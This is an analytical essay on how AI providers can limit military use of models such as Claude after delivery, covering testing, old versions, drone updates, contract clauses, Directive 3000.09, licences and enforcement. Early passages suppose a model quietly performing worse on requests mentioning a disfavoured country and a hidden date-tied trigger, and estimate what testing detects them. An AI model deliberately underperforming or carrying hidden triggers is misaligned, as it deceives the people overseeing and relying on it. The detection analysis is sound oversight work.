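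A model that performs slightly worse on certain tasks may be the hardest to detect. Suppose a model normally finds 90% of the missile launchers in photographs, but only 85% when the request mentions a country whose invasion the provider opposes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers need about 700 photographs for each kind of request. If the difference is one percentage point, they need about 15,000 for each. They also have to think of testing whether mentioning that country changes the results.

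A buyer with several suppliers can also give 1,000 reports to three rival models and have people read the cases where one disagrees with the other two. This works better if the providers have different politics and training data, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The Pentagon has also limited its own time for testing. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered arrangements that would let the military deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This supports Katsas's view that the military will not be content with old versions. But a buyer worried about hidden limits would do better to test for longer.

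Testing can therefore find nearly all open refusals and many crude triggers, but it can't prove that a model has no hidden limit. The same is true of a model from a company that accepts "all lawful uses", because signing a contract doesn't change what testers can find in the weights. The Pentagon may reasonably trust such a company more, but it would still be relying on trust, which Lin said the case against Anthropic was ultimately about.

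### Keeping the old version

If the Pentagon distrusts a new version, it can refuse it and keep the old one, as long as the contract allows this. The installed copy will still work as it did when it was approved.

What the old version loses is its position relative to newer models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to AI models. The length of task that the best model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later measurements put the doubling time closer to four months. If an installed version is *m* months old and the doubling time is *d* months, the newest model can handle tasks

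2^(*m*/*d*)

times as long:

| Age of the installed version | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

Katsas is right that a frozen model soon becomes a handicap for work such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, particularly if the enemy is using a newer model. But a two-year-old model that was good at translating intercepted messages or summarising supply reports will still do those jobs well.

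A model's knowledge also goes out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) found that language models got worse at predicting text the further it was from their training period, and that using larger models did not solve the problem. An analyst can paste in a description of a new missile, but first has to realise that the model has no information about it.

A military that needs a newer model can get one from a provider other than Anthropic. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it replaced Claude with models from several rivals in roughly seven months. If those rivals are six months behind, a customer that refuses the leading provider's next version can have something as good about six months later. The leading provider has leverage during that gap, and more if the customer has built all its software around the provider's model. It has almost no leverage if its rivals' models are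 already as good.

That leverage also comes mostly from the threat to withhold a model, which needs no secrecy. A hidden limit would be a poor substitute, because many employees would have to know about it or fail to notice it, and a leak would ruin the company's government business. A provider is more likely to limit a model by accident. For example, it might train a new version to be more cautious with the public about nerve agents, and so make it less useful to army medics. Ordinary testing would usually catch this, and the military could keep the old version while the provider fixed the new one.

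### Devices that rarely get updates

Influence through the next version takes longest to reach edge devices, because installing a new version on them is slow. Over a battlefield radio link carrying one megabit per second, sending a 10 GB model to a single drone takes

80,000 megabits ÷ 1 megabit per second = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours, during which the link can carry nothing else. Over a fast cable at a depot it takes 80 seconds. So the military will mostly update these devices when they come back to base, and a drone in a storage crate may wait years.

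Suppose the provider releases a version every six months, and the military updates each drone every two years, spreading the updates evenly over that time. At any time the fleet contains four versions. A change the provider makes in training reaches half the drones a year after the military starts installing it, and the last of them after two years. If the provider made the change to object to a particular war, the war might end before the change reached the whole fleet.

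The delay also hurts the military when it wants the change. A fault in the drones' version stays there until the next depot visit. If the fault is a hidden trigger tied to a date, that date may arrive before the drones are updated.

For many of these devices, though, the military can make its own changes. If it can read a model's weights, it can train an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that adjusts how the model behaves. A 50 MB adapter would take about seven minutes to send over the same radio link. The small programs that recognise vehicles in a drone's camera images are even easier to change, because a drone maker can retrain them on new photographs without involving a language-model company.

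A military that doesn't want to depend on its supplier therefore has a reason to put open-weight models on its drones, even if those models are less capable. It can examine them, remove their refusals and adapt them to a new decoy the week it appears. It also doesn't have to install the developer's later versions if it dislikes them.

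## What can a contract enforce after delivery?

A military needs almost no permission from the developer to use an open-weight model. It needs a contract to use a model like Claude, whose weights are not public, and once the provider has handed over a copy, that contract may be the provider's only remaining way to limit its use. The provider can forbid specific uses that the law allows, or it can permit every lawful use and rely on existing law to rule out the worst ones.

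Anthropic banned two specific uses in an addendum to its usage policy for military and intelligence customers, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions as recently as July 2025, when it awarded the company a $200 million contract, Rosen notes in *Expert Comment*.

Six months later the Pentagon changed its policy. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force. OpenAI accepted such a term in February and negotiated some exceptions.

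### What OpenAI's clauses forbid

OpenAI's published clause allows "all lawful purposes" and then sets limits. It bans using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit depends on rules that the government writes, whereas Anthropic's ban has no such condition.

OpenAI's surveillance terms are closer to a named prohibition. The original wording ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The language added on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data that the Pentagon buys. But agencies can often buy such data lawfully, and the new language opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. The new language also doesn't cover surveillance that collects Americans'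 information incidentally.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

No US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. Whether OpenAI's ban applies therefore depends mostly on Pentagon policy, especially Directive 3000.09.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually. A commander who sends 50 drones to destroy any air-defence launcher in a certain valley between noon and two o'clock may have exercised enough judgment,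 even if nobody chose the individual launchers.

OpenAI's clause applies where policy requires human control, but the main policy requires human judgment, a looser standard. Read strictly, the clause could forbid very little. OpenAI could argue that both sides meant "control" in a broad sense, and a judge might agree, since courts try not to read a clause as having no effect.

Even on the strict reading, OpenAI's clause would prohibit some uses. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Commanders may not use it in any other way without further approval. If a unit let OpenAI's model choose targets for a missile that the Pentagon had approved only as semi-autonomous, that would violate the directive and therefore the contract. If the Pentagon had approved the missile as fully autonomous, OpenAI's clause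 would probably allow the same use, but Anthropic's ban would not.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, is one of the officials in the first round. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks don't need this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for "urgent military need".

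The directive also doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. The Pentagon could call a cloud-hosted model that writes target lists a planning aid, which would exempt it. Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, writes that neither law nor policy has properly dealt with the harm such systems may do to civilians, although armed forces have already used them in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

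### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the weapons and surveillance rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the rules could not loosen its limits. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for only one document, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. That date appears in a sentence about testing AI before the military deploys it in autonomous systems. Citing a document by date is a normal way to specify which version a contract applies, so the Pentagon would probably have to keep testing OpenAI's models to the 2023 standard.

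The sentence about human control has no date and refers to what law or policy "requires", which more naturally means the rules in force when the military uses the model. The years in the surveillance passage are part of the names of laws, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress has amended many times. An unpublished part of the contract may tie it more firmly to the rules as they stood on a particular date.

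This became a practical question on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Michael had told a Senate hearing in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a quick rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what Hegseth would do if the new version cut back testing or human judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

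Suppose a new directive let a type of missile choose its own targets, where the old one required an operator to select them. If the contract follows whatever policy is current, OpenAI's limit weakens as soon as the directive takes effect, with no change to the contract. If the contract follows the 2023 version, the military has to apply older rules to OpenAI's models than to everyone else's. Even the 2023 version lets the Pentagon approve fully autonomous weapons, so tying OpenAI's clause to that version would not make it a ban.

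A clause that follows current law can also become stricter if the law does. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the human-judgment rule and the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Providers currently lack this kind of evidence, and they would still need permission to see the records.

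### What if the military moves the model to a drone?

Neither company's known limits on use mention where the model runs, so Anthropic's two bans apply equally in a data centre and on a drone. Using Claude in a Virginia data centre to run an autonomous attack would break them, but using it on board a drone only to translate radio messages would not.

A model's licence determines whether the military may move it. Under its purchasing rules, the Pentagon normally accepts the licence that a commercial software seller offers the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or doesn't meet users' needs. The government then gets only the rights that the licence grants. It usually gets much broader rights in software that it pays a company to develop, and if it pays for all the development, it can generally copy and modify the software as it likes. Claude is a commercial product,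 but an adapter that a contractor trained for the Pentagon at public expense might not be, so the government could have far more freedom with the adapter than with the model it adjusts.

A move to an edge device could therefore have several legal results:

| What the licence grants | What a move to a drone would require or mean |
|---|---|
| Access to a model on the provider's servers | A new agreement, because the customer has no copy to move |
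| A copy for named systems or networks | The provider's consent, without which it is a breach |
| A copy for any government system | Nothing new, though the limits on use still apply |
| An open-weight model such as gpt-oss | Nothing |

If OpenAI has described its agreement accurately, its licence is in one of the first two rows. A provider that wants a court to enforce a cloud-only term should write the term into the licence and define "cloud".

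In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI systems. Trope analyses the guide in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. The Pentagon needs rights not only to run an AI system but also to maintain, repair and upgrade it throughout its life. Depending on the negotiations, it may get the right to do this work without the original contractor.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Army and Air Force lacked rights to technical data for equipment including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. This restricted their maintenance plans. A military without the right to retrain a model would have a similar problem, but if the provider grants that right, the military can also train the model to stop refusing requests. The provider could still forbid particular uses in the same contract.

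### How a limit passes down the chain

The company that trains a model often has no contract with the soldiers who use it. It may license the model to a prime contractor such as Palantir. The contractor runs its product on a cloud company's servers and sells it to the Pentagon, which gives a unit access. Anthropic's models had been in federal use since 2024, but the company got its first direct contract with the Pentagon only in 2025, according to Wiley.

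A contract generally binds only the parties that sign it. Suppose Anthropic's licence forbids Palantir to let customers use Claude in autonomous weapons, but Palantir leaves this limit out of its contract with the Pentagon. If a military unit then uses Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic may have a claim against Palantir, but the Pentagon has broken no promise to either company. If Palantir did include the limit, the Pentagon's promise is to Palantir, and Anthropic, as a subcontractor, usually could not bring a contract claim against the government. It would have to persuade Palantir to bring a claim against Palantir's most important customer.

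The January policy makes such a gap more likely. If the Pentagon requires "any lawful use" from the prime contractor, and the provider's licence forbids some lawful uses, the contractor has promised more than it can deliver. The contractor's easiest solution is to use a different model. The policy can therefore put pressure on a provider that has never negotiated with the Pentagon.

### From a suspected breach to a deleted copy

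To enforce a contractual limit, a provider first has to learn of a breach, which it may never do without access to the system. It then has to prove the breach. If the evidence is classified, the provider's lawyers need clearances, and the government can still ask the court to keep the evidence out as a state secret.

Courts may be unable to settle a contract dispute when the evidence is secret. In 1991 the Pentagon cancelled the A-12, a stealth aircraft for the Navy, and blamed its contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. They replied that the government had failed to share stealth technology they needed. The courts could not examine that defence without exposing secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the case began, so the government could not recover about $1.35 billion it had paid, and the contractors could not collect about $1.2 billion more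 they claimed.

The ruling was narrow, but the same approach would be bad for a provider whose model was already on the military's servers, because the model would keep running if the court left everything as it was.

A provider that proved its case would probably get money rather than an order for the military to stop. Courts that hear contract claims against the United States generally award damages and rarely order the government to keep a promise. Damages normally make up for financial losses, and a provider may lose no money when the military uses its model to choose a target. Copyright doesn't help much, because the law gives owners compensation but no injunction when the government infringes, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Anthropic won one of its two lawsuits in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal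 and baseless’*) and lost the other in September, but both challenged its exclusion, and neither alleged that the military had broken the usage policy.

The remaining remedy is to end the contract, the only remedy OpenAI names. But stopping work may be a breach. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause in Pentagon contracts requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is resolved, which can take years. Commercial contracts rarely contain such a rule. The Pentagon also buys AI through "other transactions", flexible agreements that most procurement regulations don't cover. In these agreements, a provider could try to negotiate a right to stop work immediately.

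A contractor that abandons a contract also risks its reputation with other agencies. Officials assess each contractor's performance at least once a year, and other agencies use the assessments when awarding contracts. Trope suggests that both concerns may have influenced Google when over 3,000 of its employees asked it to cancel its work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The employees warned in their letter that the technology was for the military and "once it's delivered it could easily be used" to help operate drones and launch weapons. Google finished the contract and then declined to seek another.

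Ending the contract does not remove a copy that the military already has. The contract can require the military to delete the files and sign a statement that it has done so, but the provider can't check whether the statement is true. If the military has a copy on each of 12 servers and keeps four backups of each, it has to delete 60 copies, some of which may be on drives that cannot leave a secure building.

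The provider also has to make sure that its limits outlast the agreement. If the provider ends the contract and the promise not to build autonomous weapons ends with it, the military may still have the model but no longer be bound by the promise. It would be using the model without a licence, but the provider's claim would then concern payment and copying, not weapons.

Since June, NSPM-11 has also required national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system on which their personnel depend. A provider that hosts its own model can promise not to switch it off, but it will still be able to unless someone else runs the model. OpenAI's right to end its contract, and any classifier that can block a request, are hard to reconcile with this policy. The Pentagon could remove the conflict by insisting on a copy that it runs itself.

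### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and added an eighth within hours. Of the eight, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and the start-up Reflection develop models. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply the cloud, and NVIDIA makes chips and open-weight models. The Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay or when the models would be available.

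The terms of most of the agreements are not public. Google's are partly known from a report by The Information, which Fudan University cites via Reuters. They reportedly allow "any lawful government purpose", but state that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. They also reportedly give Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If the government decides that a use is lawful and the supervision appropriate, Google apparently cannot block it.

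Warren asked Hegseth on 6 July to provide the full terms of all eight agreements by 20 July. She asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. The answers would show whether the Pentagon objected to limits in general or only to Anthropic's.

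Congress has some ways to follow what the military is doing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress when it waives the directive's review. These duties cover weapons, not compliance with a provider's usage policy, so a classified planning tool that broke a contract might not appear in any of the reports.

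Lawmakers can also question the companies directly, but that has become harder. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed an executive order requiring federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged, according to a client alert listed beside Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A provider that wanted to tell a Senate committee about a suspected government breach would therefore have to involve the government.

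### Who should decide which uses are acceptable?

The government's main argument against named prohibitions is about democratic accountability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 argues that soldiers answer to the president, who answers to the voters. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove the board of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own rules, a commander might have to follow several companies' policies in one operation, including some that contradicted each other.

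Amodei accepts much of this, and has said that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". But he claims that a company may still refuse to supply its product for certain purposes. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), says that a customer may reject a seller's terms and a seller may refuse a customer's demands. As Rosen points out, the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract or invited other companies to bid without calling Anthropic a security risk.

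The seller's right to refuse is easiest to defend before a sale, when the buyer can still go elsewhere. It is harder to defend when soldiers depend on the product and no other model is ready, because a refusal then comes closer to a veto. The seller has a better case if the buyer accepted the limit in writing at the start, since the buyer knew about it when deciding to rely on the model. Anthropic was in this position when the Pentagon asked for a change.

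The democratic argument is also weaker when the public and Congress cannot see the terms. In practice, "lawful" means what the executive branch's lawyers consider lawful, at least until a court disagrees, and Hegseth can revise a directive without a vote. Rosen concludes that contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI. That seems right, and it is a reason for Congress to write such rules, but until it does, contracts may be the only source of limits stricter than current law.

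### What a provider will dare to enforce

In late February 2026 Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or designate it a supply chain risk if it refused to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Invoking the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation, which he chose, treated it as too dangerous to use.

The government may not have achieved much by using the Defense Production Act. The act lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. The usual regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The act has also never been tested as a way to make a company retrain a model to remove its refusals. But a company would have to contest an order while the government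 was demanding its product for a war.

Exclusion proved the more useful threat, partly because its scope was unclear. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". According to Wiley, government lawyers later told the California court that, despite the designation, contractors could keep using Claude for other work and could even use it as a tool to write software for a Pentagon system. By then, some defence companies had dropped Claude.

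A provider may stand to lose more revenue from other customers than from the contract itself. Suppose it earns $200 million a year from the Pentagon and $3 billion from companies that also do military work. If an exclusion drives away a tenth of that $3 billion in business, the provider loses $300 million on top of the contract. It therefore has good reason not to act on a sign of a breach that is only ambiguous, such as a classifier's alarm or a remark in a meeting.

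NSPM-11 makes the threat permanent by telling agencies to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes this to cover companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The memo's text is less explicit, since it is directed against a company's ability to disable a system and does not mention usage policies. A provider might comply if it kept a named prohibition in its contract but had no way to switch off the model. It would be at much greater risk of losing its contracts if it enforced the prohibition by cutting off service, even if the military had broken the contract first.
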